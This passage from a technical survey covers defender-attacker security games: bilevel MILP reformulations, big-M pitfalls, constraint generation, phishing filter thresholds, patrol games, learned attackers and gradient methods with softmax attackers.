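The two linear programs for an MDP also describe the attacker's best response. Let ρ(s,a) be the attacker's occupancy measure, the expected discounted number of times it takes action a in state s. If v_A satisfies the Bellman inequalities and ρ satisfies the conservation law for visits, then either of two conditions guarantees that both are optimal.

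Complementary slackness: ρ(s,a) [v_A(s) − Q_A(s,a)] = 0 for every state and action.

Strong duality: Σₛ μ(s) v_A(s) = Σₛ,ₐ Rₓ(s,a) ρ(s,a).

Complementary slackness means the attacker takes an action only if no other action is better. Strong duality means the value given by v_A equals the reward under ρ. That value can never be smaller than the reward, so the two are equal only at an optimum.

Kleinert, Labbé and colleagues (2019), in *There's No Free Lunch*, describe the choice between strong duality and complementary slackness for general linear bi-level problems. Strong duality leaves products of variables, while complementary slackness leaves either-or conditions that binary variables can express, so practitioners often prefer complementary slackness. However, each condition needs its own binary variable. *Single-leader multi-follower games for the regulation of two-sided Mobility-as-a-Service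 markets* (2021) points out that under strong duality, the number of extra binary variables does not depend on the size of the follower's problem, and the products can be made linear if the leader's variables are integers.

Sensors meet that condition. The conservation law then contains the products (1 − x(s)) ρ(s,a), because an attacker caught in s never reaches another state. Four big-M inequalities linearise each product, so the general-sum sensor problem becomes an exact MILP whose only binary variables are the sensor placements. In the example with 1,000 states, a defender with 20 possible sites needs 20 binary variables instead of 10,020. The program has more continuous variables, though, and it needs a bound on how often the attacker can visit each state.

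If the defender adds a cost x(s,a) to each action, the strong duality equation contains x(s,a) ρ(s,a), a product of two continuous unknowns. Complementary slackness avoids this product once binary variables split it into two conditions, one on ρ(s,a) and one on the bracket. The added cost then appears only in the bracket, where it is linear.

| Defence | Complementary slackness | Strong duality |
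|---|---|---|
| Sensors or blocked actions | MILP, with yes-or-no variables for the defence and for every attacker action | MILP, with yes-or-no variables for the defence only |
| Added costs, or amounts for existing decoys | MILP, with yes-or-no variables for every attacker action | Products of continuous unknowns remain |
| Randomised moves | Products of continuous unknowns remain | Products of continuous unknowns remain |

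### Choosing M

Salas proves that a large enough M exists for any linear bi-level problem whose set of possible decisions is closed and bounded. The theorem doesn't give a value for M, and many users have found one by trial and error, solving the MILP with a chosen M and raising it if any variable has hit its limit. Pineda and Morales (2018), in *Solving Linear Bilevel Problems Using Big-Ms*, give an example where this fails. The leader picks x between 0 and 2 to maximise x + y, and the follower then picks the smallest y ≥ 0 that satisfies x − 0.01y ≤ 1. The best choice is x = 2, which forces y = 100 and gives the leader 102.

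At that solution, one of the follower's dual variables equals 100. If the user sets its limit to 50, the MILP excludes the solution and returns x = 1, y = 0 and a total of 1. At this false optimum the dual variables are 1 and 0, far from the limit, so the check does not detect the error. Pineda and Morales tried more than 20 settings of the commercial solver CPLEX and got the wrong answer every time. With a limit of 200, the MILP returns 102.

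The same can happen to a defender. Suppose each unit of the decoy's apparent value costs 0.6 instead of 0.1. The decoy is still worthwhile, since it gives 0.90 − 0.6 × 8/9 ≈ 0.367 and doing nothing gives 0. Now suppose the modeller sets M = 1 in the attacker's inequalities but M = 0.5 in the defender's. The inequality for the unused route through B, which should be switched off, now requires v_D ≤ 0.5. The decoy then appears to give 0.5 − 0.533 < 0, so the program's solution has no decoy.

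Kleinert and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can check that a given M excludes no corner point of the follower's dual problem. They also prove that checking M against only the follower's optimal dual solutions is as hard as solving the bi-level problem itself. Buchheim (2023), in *Bilevel linear optimization belongs to NP and admits polynomial-size KKT-based reformulations*, shows that a method can compute a valid M in polynomial time without being able to find the smallest one. This corrects part of Kleinert and colleagues' conclusion that there was no hope of an efficient general method for verifying or computing a correct M.

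Buchheim's M is valid but can be enormous. It builds on a bound for the corner points of a linear program with m equality constraints and integer data. The bound is m! times the largest right-hand side times the (m − 1)th power of the largest coefficient. With ten constraints and numbers up to 100, the bound is about 3.6 × 10²⁶, far too large for a solver that works with about 16 significant digits.

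An attacker's MDP has much better bounds. If rewards lie between 0 and R_max and the discount factor is γ, no value can exceed R_max/(1 − γ), and the expected discounted visits sum to exactly 1/(1 − γ). In the four-state network with the database worth 100 and γ = 0.8, these bounds are 500 for values and 5 for visits. Negative rewards, or costs that the defender adds, widen the range, and the modeller must allow for that.

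The defender can tighten the bounds further by solving the attacker's MDP once without any defence. Sensors never raise the attacker's value, so the undefended value of s′ is a valid M in W(s,s′) ≥ v(s′) − M x(s). In the four-state network, this gives an M of 60 for the file server and 100 for the database, instead of 500 for both.

A tight M matters because a large one weakens the relaxation. In the six-node network, M = 1 gave a first bound of 0.187. With M = 1.5, setting x(B), x(C) and x(E) to two thirds is enough to close all three routes in the relaxation, so the first bound falls to 0. The MILP still has the correct optimum, but the solver must search more branches to prove it.

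A very large M can produce wrong answers, because solvers accept a yes-or-no variable that is only close to 0 or 1, often within 0.00001. With M = 100,000, setting x(B), x(C) and x(E) to 0.00001 switches off the inequalities on all three routes. The solver could then report that the attacker has no chance of success against a network with practically no sensors. Some solvers can instead branch directly on the rule that at most one of two quantities may be nonzero. This avoids M, so it suits problems with no known valid bound.

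### Randomised moves and a grid of probabilities

A defender who patrols at random chooses probabilities x(d|s), so the attacker's and defender's values both appear in products with continuous unknowns. Vorobeychik and Singh write the exact program with these products, and then approximate it with a MILP. They allow each probability only K values, such as 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and use a yes-or-no variable to record which value applies. Every product now contains a yes-or-no variable, and big-M inequalities remove it. (In the MILP's formula for the players' payoffs, the corrected paper prints a minus sign before the discounted future value, where the exact program has a plus.)

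Rounding a commitment is risky because a small change in the defender's probabilities can change the attacker's reply. Vorobeychik and Singh state a bound on the loss from restricting these probabilities to a grid. Let ε be the largest distance from any probability to the nearest grid value. For each attacker reply, sum the absolute values of the defender's payoffs over all the defender's pure strategies. The loss is at most ε times the largest of these sums.

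Their proof takes the best commitment and the attacker's reply to it, and moves to a nearby grid point where that reply is still best. It assumes that such a point exists, but this game shows that it may not. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Attacker: Left | Attacker: Middle | Attacker: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender: Up | 0, 0 | 1, 0.55 | 0, 1 |
| Defender: Down | 0, 1 | 1, 0.55 | 0, 0 |

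If the defender plays Up with probability p, the attacker gets 1 − p from Left, 0.55 from Middle and p from Right. Middle is a best reply only when p is between 0.45 and 0.55, and the defender then gets 1. If the grid allows only p = 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, the attacker can always get at least 2/3 from Left or Right, so it never plays Middle and the defender gets 0. Since ε is 1/6 and the largest sum is 2, the stated bound allows a loss of at most 1/3, but the actual loss is 1.

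A fine enough grid would fix this example because it would contain a point between 0.45 and 0.55. But if Middle gave the attacker a payoff of exactly 0.5, only p = 0.5 would work, and a grid with an even number of equally spaced values from 0 to 1 never contains it. Finer grids are therefore reliable only if the defender can make the desired reply strictly best for the attacker. The bound also applies to mixtures of complete plans, whereas the MILP rounds the probabilities in each state, and the defender's total payoff is not linear in those probabilities.

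The MILP nevertheless did well in tests. Vorobeychik and Singh generated 100 random games with two actions per player in each state, a discount factor of 0.95 and payoffs between 0 and 1 that depended only on the state. They solved the MILP with CPLEX, using five probability values, and the exact program with the nonlinear solver KNITRO, using ten random restarts.

| States | Exact program: defender's payoff | Exact program: seconds | MILP: defender's payoff | MILP: seconds |
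|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 9.83 | 375.26 | 10.16 | 5.28 |
| 6 | 9.64 | 1,963.53 | 11.26 | 24.85 |

The MILP was more than 70 times faster and found better solutions, even though it only approximates the problem. KNITRO searches locally, so it can stop at a solution that is better only than nearby ones. It found a feasible solution in only 80% of the games, while CPLEX solved every MILP.

These games are tiny, and adding a sixth state multiplied the MILP's running time by 4.7. If each further state did the same, ten states would take over three hours. Two sizes are too few to establish a growth rate, and solvers and computers have improved since 2012, but the test gives little reason to expect this MILP to handle a network with hundreds of states.

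### Phishing one employee after another

Sometimes the attacker's problem has enough structure that the inner level can be removed without listing the attacker's states. In *An Initial Study on Personalized Filtering Thresholds*, Zhao, An and Kiekintveld model an attacker who sends employees tailored phishing emails, one at a time, to get a credential that some of them may hold. The defender sets how strict each employee's email filter is. A stricter filter stops more phishing but also blocks more legitimate mail.

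For employee u, let x be the probability that a phishing email gets past the filter, a the probability that the employee falls for it, and k the probability that the employee holds the credential. Each email costs the attacker c. The credential is worth L to the attacker, and its theft costs the defender L. The attacker can email the same employee repeatedly and stop at any time. The MDP's state is the set of employees not yet compromised, so 80 employees give 2⁸⁰ states, about 10²⁴.

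The attacker needs 1/(ax) emails on average to compromise this employee, at an expected cost of c/(ax), and gains L with probability k. The attempt therefore pays only if Lk > c/(ax), or equivalently

x > c / (L a k).

Zhao and colleagues prove that the attacker's optimal plan targets exactly the employees who meet this condition, regardless of who else is on the list. The attacker continues until it has the credential or runs out of worthwhile targets, so it obtains the credential with probability 1 − ∏(1 − k), where the product is over the targeted employees. The order in which it approaches them doesn't matter to the defender.

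The best filter setting x for each employee is then either the threshold, which is just strict enough to make the employee not worth attacking, or 1, which leaves the mail unfiltered. A setting in between would block legitimate mail without changing the final outcome, since the attacker would send more emails. The problem now has one yes-or-no variable per employee and no inner level.

In their two-employee example, L is 100 and both employees always fall for an email that reaches them. Each email to the first costs 5, and that employee holds the credential with probability 0.4. Each email to the second costs 60, and that employee holds it with probability 0.9. The thresholds are 0.125 and about 0.667. If the filters let emails through with probabilities 0.4 and 0.9, the attacker targets both employees and gets the credential with probability 1 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.94. It starts with the first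 employee, although a single email to the second has a higher expected profit (21 against 11), because success with the first would avoid the higher cost of emailing the second.

Lowering the filters to the two thresholds would end the attack. On the filter curve Zhao and colleagues use in their tests, this would block about 8% of the first employee's legitimate mail and 0.6% of the second's.

At the threshold, the attacker is indifferent between attacking and stopping, and the model assumes that it stops. Zhao and colleagues state that the defender's payoff doesn't depend on how the attacker breaks ties, but their proof assumes that the attacker stops. A defender should therefore set each filter slightly below the threshold. The reduction also assumes that employees don't become more suspicious with each email, which Zhao and colleagues list as a limitation.

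Their solver took under 60 seconds on average for 70 employees and under 110 seconds for 80, over 50 random problems of each size. With 5 to 20 employees, the resulting filters gave the defender significantly higher payoffs than both the best uniform filter and an earlier method that assumes the attacker chooses a group of employees in advance.

### What the intruder can see of a patrol

The form of the program can also depend on what the attacker observes. Kira, Kamiyama and colleagues (2019), in *On Dynamic Patrolling Security Games*, model a guard and an intruder who walk around a building at the same time. At each time step, the guard earns a reward that depends on both positions, for example one that falls with the square of the distance between them and is zero when an obstacle blocks the view. The intruder loses the same amount, so the game is zero-sum, and tries to reach a target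 with as little total loss as possible. Kira and colleagues make a copy of the floor plan for each time step, so a walk becomes a path through these copies.

| What the intruder knows | Intruder's problem | Guard's program |
|---|---|---|
| The guard's exact route | Shortest path | MILP |
| The probabilities of the guard's routes | Shortest path | Linear program |
| The probabilities, and the guard's position at every step | MDP | Products of continuous unknowns |

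Suppose the intruder knows only the probability f(e) that the guard makes each move e. The expected cost of each intruder move is then linear in f. The intruder's shortest-path problem is a linear program, and its dual is a maximisation, like the guard's problem. The guard can therefore maximise over f and the dual variables together in one linear program. If the guard must commit to a single route that the intruder learns, each f(e) has to be 0 or 1, and the same program becomes a MILP.

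An intruder who sees the guard at every step can change course, so its costs depend on how the guard's position is likely to change. The guard's probabilities multiply the intruder's future values, so the program contains the same kind of products as Vorobeychik and Singh's exact program.

Kira and colleagues' program for this third case maximises the sum of the values of all states. This correctly finds the intruder's best response to one fixed patrol. It can give a wrong answer when the guard is also choosing the patrol, because a patrol can raise the sum by doing better in states that are never reached. Maximising only the value of the starting state corrects this.

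In the tests, finding the intruder's reply was far easier than finding the best patrol. For a fixed random-walk patrol on a 100 × 100 grid with 200 time steps, Kira and colleagues exactly solved the third case's MDP, which has 20 billion states. They computed optimal patrols only for the linear program, on grids of up to 10 × 10 with up to 100 time steps, and described the computing time as not insignificant. If people can stay put or step to any of the four neighbouring cells, the largest of these programs has about 100,000 variables. They did not test the MILP or the program with products, and acknowledge that both are difficult to solve for larger problems.

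## Adding attacker responses one at a time: algorithms and tests

The programs in the previous section contain variables or constraints for every state of the attacker's MDP, so they are too large to write down when the attacker has billions of states. Constraint generation uses a short list of attack plans instead. The defender solves its problem against the plans on the list, then computes the attacker's true best response to the resulting defence. If that response does better against the defence than every plan on the list, the defender adds it to the list and solves the problem again. The method works well when a few plans are enough to rule out every bad defence.

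### The procedure and why it stops

In the zero-sum case, the defender looks for the smallest number w that is at least V_A(x, π) for every attack policy π. The master problem imposes this condition only for policies on a list L.

1. Start with an empty list L.
2. Solve the master problem: choose x in X and w ≥ 0 to minimise w, subject to w ≥ V_A(x, π) for every π in L.
3. Keep x fixed and solve the attacker's MDP. Call the best response π* and its value V.
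4. If V ≤ w, stop. Otherwise add π* to L and return to step 2.

The master problem leaves out constraints, so w is a lower bound on the attacker value that the defender can achieve. If V ≤ w, the current defence x is optimal. If V > w, then π* is not yet on the list, because every listed policy is worth at most w against x. The attacker has finitely many deterministic stationary policies, so the algorithm eventually stops. A defender who runs out of time can keep the best defence found so far, and the gap between its V and the latest w is the most that any other defence could improve on it.

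With yes-or-no sensors, V_A(x, π) isn't linear in x, but a linear lower bound can replace it. Let q(s) be the probability that an attacker following π, with no sensors in place, reaches the target by way of state s. Each sensor removes at most that much from the attacker's chances, so

V_A(x, π) ≥ V_A(0, π) − Σₛ q(s) x(s).

The bound is too low if one route passes two sensors, because it subtracts that route twice. It becomes exact for the placement that produced π* if we change π* so that the attacker gives up in every state that placement watches. If the master problem returns that placement again, w equals V and the procedure stops. There are finitely many placements, so the procedure still ends at an optimum.

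The procedure takes four rounds for two visible sensors in the six-node network. Every placement ties in the first round, and the table shows the run in which the solver then returns D and E.

| Round | Sensors | w | Best response | V | Constraint added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, E | 0 | B | 0.80 | w ≥ 0.80 (1 − x(B)) |
| 2 | B, D | 0 | C | 0.80 | w ≥ 0.80 (1 − x(C)) |
| 3 | B, C | 0 | D, then E | 0.35 | w ≥ 0.35 (1 − x(D) − x(E)) |
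| 4 | B, C | 0.35 | D, then E | 0.35 | none |

Four rounds save little when there are only six placements to check. The lower bound also stayed at 0 until the list contained all three routes, so stopping after round 3 would have given the right answer without proof that it was right.

### Blocking the steps of an attack plan

Letchford and Vorobeychik applied constraint generation to attackers whose state is a set of true-or-false facts, the setting where choosing mitigations is PSPACE-complete. Their game is general-sum, so the master problem must also say what the attacker does. It chooses the mitigations and one feasible attack plan together, in whatever way suits the defender best, subject to a constraint for each listed plan p:

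attacker's payoff from the chosen plan ≥ U_A(p) − Z δ(p).

Here U_A(p) is the value of plan p to the attacker, δ(p) is 1 if some mitigation blocks an action in p, and Z is a big-M constant that switches the constraint off when δ(p) = 1. The proof is the same as before, except that the master problem now gives an upper bound on the defender's payoff.

A new plan is useful if it beats the plans already on the list, even if it isn't the attacker's best. A fast heuristic planner can often find such a plan. If it finds none, a better plan may still exist, so an exact planner has to check the final defence.

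They tested three versions on the same 20 problems they used to compare tie-breaking rules, which have up to 490 possible actions and 27 goals. The problems come from the "pathways" domain of the 2006 International Planning Competition, which concerns chemical reactions in cells, not computer networks. Each mitigation blocked one action at a cost of 1. With an exact integer program as the planner, most problems were too hard to solve. Cutting that planner off early made most of them solvable. The heuristic planner SGPLAN was up to 100 times faster than the version cut off early, and solved all but one problem in 10 to 100 seconds each.

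Solving the defender's whole problem with SGPLAN was many orders of magnitude faster than computing the attacker's best plan exactly with no defence in place. Letchford and Vorobeychik attribute this to the first master problem, which they say already blocks some actions. As they write the program, however, the first master problem contains no attacker plans, so the defender's best solution is to buy no mitigations and assume that the attacker does nothing. A likelier explanation is that SGPLAN finds the early plans quickly, and the exact planner is needed only after the mitigations have removed much of the attacker's problem.

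Weak tie-breaking needs an extra step, because each round finds only one best response and the attacker may have another that is worse for the defender. When the procedure would otherwise stop, it solves another integer program that fixes the attacker's payoff at its best value and searches for the plan that hurts the defender most. If that plan is worse for the defender than expected, the procedure adds it to the list. The extra step had essentially no effect on the running time, and the choice of tie-breaking rule had none on the defender's payoff.

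Ties matter much more when the defender's costs depend on the exact route the attacker takes. *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction* (2026) examines a 2025 model by Yeh and colleagues in which the defender's supply costs depend on which of several equally short paths the shortest-path routine returns, so two correct programs can report different costs for the same defence.

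Letchford and Vorobeychik also tested a greedy heuristic, which starts by finding the attacker's best plan. For each goal that plan achieves, it finds the lowest-cost set of actions whose removal would stop the plan from achieving the goal, and recomputes the attacker's reply. It then blocks the set that helps the defender most, and repeats until no set's benefit exceeds its cost. The resulting defences were nearly as good as the optimal ones. The heuristic was about ten times faster than the exact method on the smaller problems and used about a tenth of the memory on the larger ones. On many of the larger problems, though, the exact method was much faster, because the heuristic computes an optimal attack plan for every set it evaluates.

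These results may not hold for networks with interchangeable routes. In the six-node network, where no single block helps, the heuristic would stop without blocking anything.

The defender may also be unsure what the attacker can do at the start. In that case, each round of the procedure solves one planning problem for each type of attacker and adds all the resulting plans. In tests with up to nine types on the four smallest problems, running time grew more slowly than exponentially with the number of types in three of the four. Merging all the types into one gave a nearly optimal defence in three of the four, but memory limits ruled out larger problems.

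### When steps can fail

The deterministic method can handle an action that sometimes fails if the attacker can retry it without limit. If the action costs C and succeeds with probability P, Letchford and Vorobeychik replace it with one that always succeeds and costs C/P, by the same reasoning as in the phishing example. This doesn't cover failures that raise an alarm or close off a route.

For those cases they model the attacker's problem as an MDP in which every action carries some chance of ending the attack. Constraint generation works as before, with occupancy measures in place of plans, but the program must list every state. They tested it on a small attack graph with 13 to 16 facts, and 16 facts can give 65,536 states. The MDP version was about ten times slower than the deterministic one, and the gap widened as the problem grew. At 16 facts it used about 20 times as much memory. It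 ran out of memory on anything larger, including all 20 competition problems.

The form of the constraints may add to the difficulty. In the MDP version, blocking any action in a policy disables that policy's constraint entirely. But an MDP policy includes actions for unlikely situations, and blocking one of these may hardly reduce the policy's value. The procedure may therefore need many more rounds than it would with a bound that subtracts only what the attacker loses.

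*Near-Optimal Interdiction of Factored MDPs* (Panda and Vorobeychik, 2017) avoids listing the states. In a factored MDP, a state is a list of yes-or-no variables, and each variable's next value depends on only a few of the others. The method represents the value function as a weighted sum of parity functions. The parity function for a set of variables equals 1 if an even number of them are true and −1 if an odd number are. With m variables, all 2ᵐ parity functions together can represent any value function exactly. The method keeps only a small subset, so both the attacker's value and the chosen defence are approximate. Panda and Vorobeychik report near-optimal defences and much better scaling than earlier work. But Vorobeychik and Pritchard (2018) call the method "somewhat limited in scalability" and say that uncertainty about the attacker made even small problems infeasible.

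### One value function for every defence

In *Scalable Initial State Interdiction for Factored MDPs*, a later paper by Panda and Vorobeychik, the defender instead alters the state in which the attack starts, at a cost for each variable changed. The best policy in an MDP doesn't depend on the starting state, so a single value function V gives the attacker's value for every defence. The defender then only has to minimise V(x₀′) plus the cost of changing the original start x₀ into x₀′. The game has to be zero-sum apart from these costs.

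Blocking an action also fits this form. The modeller adds a variable that must be true for the action to work, and the defender sets it to false at the start. For example, suppose the state of the six-node network records whether B and C have sensors, while D and E have none. Write φ_B for the function that is −1 if B has a sensor and 1 if it doesn't, define φ_C in the same way, and let φ_BC be their product. The attacker's value at the entry node is then

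V = 0.6875 + 0.1125 φ_B + 0.1125 φ_C − 0.1125 φ_BC.

This gives 0.80 with no sensor or one sensor and 0.35 with both. If the approximation leaves out φ_BC and keeps the other weights, it gives 0.91 with no sensors, 0.69 with one and 0.46 with both. A defender with one sensor would then expect a large improvement from a placement that achieves nothing. More generally, a defender who minimises an approximate value tends to choose defences whose value the approximation underestimates.

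Panda and Vorobeychik compare four ways to find V and then minimise it.

| Method | How it finds V | How it picks the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Linear program over chosen parity functions | Integer program, exact for the approximate V |
| Linear learning | Reinforcement learning, adding parity functions as needed | Integer program, exact for the learned V |
| Neural network, first version | Reinforcement learning | Random changes to one variable at a time, kept if they help |
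| Neural network, second version | Reinforcement learning | Repeated integer programs on a linear approximation |

Reinforcement learning here means estimating values from simulated attacks. The neural-network versions add a second source of error, because their searches can stop at a defence that is better than similar defences but not the best overall.

The tests used competition problems about keeping computers running, choosing university courses and fighting wildfires, with up to 60 state variables, or about 10¹⁸ states. Panda and Vorobeychik concede that these problems have limited connection to security. All four methods gave the defender similar results, far better than doing nothing or changing variables at random. The learning methods were faster than the baseline, and the second neural-network version tended to scale best. Running times in the computer-maintenance problems were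 roughly 1,000 to 10,000 seconds. The agreement between the methods is encouraging, but Panda and Vorobeychik compare none of them with an exact optimum, although the smallest problem, with ten variables and 1,024 states, could have been solved exactly.

This approach also needs less computation to handle uncertainty about the attacker. The learned V covers every starting state, including the variables that only the attacker knows, so the defender can average it over possible attackers without solving a planning problem for each one. In tests with 500 sampled attackers, averaging did much better than preparing for the worst one and added little to the time needed to learn V.

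Vorobeychik and Pritchard say the next open problem is to model an attacker who can't see the full state of the system. Such an attacker would get information about hidden weaknesses from visible mitigations, and the defender could use those mitigations to suggest weaknesses that don't exist.

### Defences that must disrupt every earlier attack

Constraint generation can take a simpler form when the defender protects some targets and the attacker chooses which others to hit. In *Best Response Intersection*, Mastin, Baxter and colleagues (2023) study a defender who can protect at most k targets and an attacker who then hits at most z of the others. The defender then runs the damaged system as well as it can. In their application, the targets are parts of a power grid.

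Suppose attack A is the best response to some defence. A defence that protects none of the targets in A leaves A just as damaging, so it can't improve on the first. Each new defence must therefore protect at least one target in every best response found so far, and the search ends when no feasible defence does. In the six-node network, the best responses to the first three placements in the table are {B}, {C} and {D, E}. No placement of two sensors protects a target in each of these sets, so the method stops after solving three attacker problems.

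Mastin and colleagues prove that the method needs at most

(k + z)! / (k! z!)

attacker problems. Each best response misses the defence that provoked it, while every later defence touches it. The skew version of Bollobás's theorem, a result in combinatorics, gives exactly this limit on the length of such a sequence. The limit is 6 for k = z = 2 and 184,756 for k = z = 10, however many targets there are. With 300 targets, there are about 10¹⁸ ways to protect ten of them.

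Part of this argument also holds for an attacker who plans in an MDP. If a new sensor placement puts no sensor on any previously unwatched state that an earlier best response might visit, the attacker can follow the same policy with no loss. The bound is weaker in an MDP because z becomes the number of states that a policy might visit, including those it visits only after a failure.

On power grids, Mastin and colleagues' method was about ten times faster than column-and-constraint generation, which copies the constraints of the whole final stage in every round. *Faster Solutions to the Interdiction Defense Problem using Suboptimal Solutions* (Ong, Mastin and colleagues, 2025) speeds up their method further by also using the nearly optimal attacks that a solver finds while searching for the best one. If such an attack does at least as much damage as the best defence found so far allows, any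 better defence must disrupt it too. Ong and colleagues prove that these extra conditions never exclude the optimum. They also choose each new defence to disrupt as many recorded attacks as possible, starting with the most damaging.

The results below are for k = z = 10. They are averages over ten runs for the first grid and single runs for the other two.

| Test grid | Attacker problems, original | Attacker problems, with extra attacks | Hours, original | Hours, with extra attacks |
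|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTS-GMLC | 413 | 115 | 3.0 | 0.9 |
| IEEE 118-bus | 1,361 | 147 | 93.8 | 21.7 |
| IEEE 300-bus | 1,405 | 288 | 91.9 | 25.7 |

All these counts are far below the limit of 184,756. With budgets of only two, the new version was slower, because choosing each defence took longer and there were few rounds to save.

### Cuts inside a single search

Constraint generation as described so far solves a new master problem in every round. Branch-and-cut builds one search tree and adds constraints, called cuts, as the search reaches solutions that violate them. Tanınmış and Sinnl use it for attackers who choose a set of items with diminishing returns. Suppose two sites can each serve customers worth 10, and customers worth 6 are within reach of both, so that the pair is worth 14. Let x₁ and x₂ be 1 if the defender removes the first or second site. The basic cut is the lower bound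 described earlier, which charges each removal at the site's full value:

w ≥ 14 − 10x₁ − 10x₂.

If the defender removes the second site, this gives w ≥ 4, although the attacker still gets 10. The improved cut puts the sites in order and charges each one only for what it adds to those before it:

w ≥ 14 − 10x₁ − 4x₂.

This gives the correct value of 10. In one configuration, basic cuts solved 56% of the test problems within an hour and improved cuts solved 73%. Adding further types of cut and constraint raised this to 93%, and the best configuration overall solved the 104 out of 108 problems mentioned earlier. As with SGPLAN, it helped to try a quick greedy attacker first and compute the exact best response only if the greedy one produced no violated cut.

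### Learned attackers

All these methods need a way to compute the attacker's reply, and recent work replaces the exact calculation with a trained model. *Co-Evolutionary Defence of Active Directory Attack Graphs via GNN-Approximated Dynamic Programming* (Goel, Ahmad and colleagues, 2025) studies Microsoft's Active Directory, which manages accounts and permissions in most large companies. The defender blocks five links, and the attacker tries routes towards an administrator's account, changing course after each failure. The attacker's state records whether each route segment has succeeded, failed or not been tried, so 100 segments give up to 3¹⁰⁰ states. A graph neural network, which takes a network's structure as input, learns to estimate the attacker's chance of success. An evolutionary search uses these estimates to improve a varied population of 100 blocking plans, which also provide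 new training data for the neural network.

On synthetic networks with 500 computers, the resulting defence left the attacker an 86.40% chance of success by exact calculation, compared with 86.32% for the best possible defence. Goel and colleagues give no figure for a random or greedy defence on these networks, so the gap may be small only because the choice of links mattered little. With 2,000 computers, the attacker succeeded 37.82% of the time against the resulting defence and 43.59% against a greedy one. Both figures come from simulating the learned attacker, because an exact calculation was infeasible. An optimal attacker would succeed at least as often, so the figures are lower bounds on the true risk, and the ranking of the two defences might change.

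*Graph4BiLO* (2026) also trains a graph neural network to predict the attacker's best value, but writes the trained network into the defender's program as mixed-integer linear constraints. After the program picks a defence, an exact solver recomputes the attacker's reply. This gives the defence's true value but doesn't show that the defence is optimal. In the tests, the attacker packs items into a knapsack rather than carrying out a multi-step attack.

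If the defender randomises, the algorithm needs a list of strategies for each side. The double oracle method computes an equilibrium between the listed strategies, adds to each list that side's best response to the other's mixture, and repeats until neither side gains from its new response. In a zero-sum game, the defender's part of the final equilibrium is also an optimal commitment. *CyGym* (2025) uses this method for network defence, with reinforcement learning in place of exact best responses. *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) speeds up the training by using a second learned model to narrow the defender's options. Learned responses weaken the guarantee of reaching an equilibrium, because the method may stop when a better response exists but training has failed to find it. *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025),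 which applies a double oracle to wildlife protection, also caps the number of rounds to limit running time, so it can stop before reaching an equilibrium.

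## Following the gradient through a smoothed attacker: theory and simulations

The methods so far search for the best defence over the whole set of choices. A gradient method starts from one defence, works out which small change would raise the defender's payoff fastest, makes that change and repeats. It suits defences that consist of amounts or probabilities, such as decoy values, added costs or patrol rates, and it can adjust many of them at once. But the method needs the defender's payoff to have a useful slope, and the payoff often has none against a perfectly rational attacker.

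### An attacker whose reply changes gradually

Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2019), in *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games*, use a test problem in which the attacker's reply already changes gradually. In one dimension, the defender picks a number α, and the attacker then picks β. The defender gets −7α − β² and the attacker gets −3(β − α)², so the attacker's best reply is β = α. If the defender treated β as fixed, it would gain 7 for each unit it lowered α and would keep lowering it without limit. In fact β falls with α, and the marginal loss from β² equals the marginal gain at α = −3.5.

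An attacker who solves an MDP switches abruptly from one policy to another, so the defender's payoff from the decoy in the six-node network jumps when the decoy's apparent value y reaches 8/9 and is flat elsewhere. If each unit of y also lowers the defender's payoff by 0.1, the slope is −0.1 everywhere except at the jump. A gradient method would then keep lowering y until it removed the decoy, even if it started at y = 0.95, where the decoy works.

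The usual remedy is to replace the exact best response with a softmax attacker, who picks action a in state s with probability

π(a|s) = exp( (Q_A(s,a) − V_A(s)) / τ ).

Here Q_A(s,a) is the value to the attacker of taking action a in state s, and V_A(s) = τ log Σₐ exp(Q_A(s,a)/τ) replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation. The temperature τ has the same units as the rewards. The attacker is nearly indifferent between actions when τ is high and nearly rational when τ is close to zero.

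This formula is also the exact solution of a slightly different MDP, in which the attacker earns a bonus at every step equal to τ times the entropy of its choice, −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s). Entropy is zero if the attacker is certain to take one action, and largest if it takes all actions equally often. Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, use this bonus to make the defender's problem well defined, because the MDP with the bonus has exactly one optimal policy and that policy is differentiable in the defence.

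The table shows the probability that a softmax attacker tries the decoy in the six-node network, where the routes through B and C are each worth 0.80 and the long route is worth 0.35.

| y | τ = 0.2 | τ = 0.05 | τ = 0.01 | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.0005 | 0.0000 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.0002 | 0 |
| 0.889 (exactly 8/9) | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 or 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1 |
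| 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1 |

Multiplying each entry by 0.90, the chance that an attempt on the decoy succeeds, gives the defender's payoff before costs. At τ = 0.05, this payoff rises steadily from almost zero at y = 0.50 to 0.30 at the threshold and 0.71 at y = 1.

### The hypergradient

The defence x affects the defender's payoff V_D directly, and also through the attacker's policy. The hypergradient adds the two effects. Writing ∇ for the derivative with respect to x, it is

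∇V_D = direct effect + E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) Q_D(sₜ,aₜ) ].

The direct effect is the change in V_D with the attacker's policy held fixed, for example because the defence costs more or makes an exploit fail more often. The expectation is over attacks by the softmax attacker, and Q_D(s,a) is the defender's expected return from the moment the attacker takes action a in state s.

The second term is easiest to derive for an attacker who decides only once. The defender's payoff is then Σₐ π(a) Q_D(a), and its gradient through the policy is Σₐ ∇π(a) Q_D(a). Since the derivative of log π(a) is ∇π(a)/π(a), this equals Σₐ π(a) ∇log π(a) Q_D(a), which is an average over the attacker's choices. In a longer attack, changing the defence shifts the attacker's choice in every state they pass through. Each state contributes a term of the same form, weighted by its expected discounted visits, and the second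 term is the sum of these contributions.

For a softmax attacker, log π is the advantage Q_A − V_A divided by τ, so

∇log π(a|s) = (1/τ) [ ∇Q_A(s,a) − Σ_b π(b|s) ∇Q_A(s,b) ].

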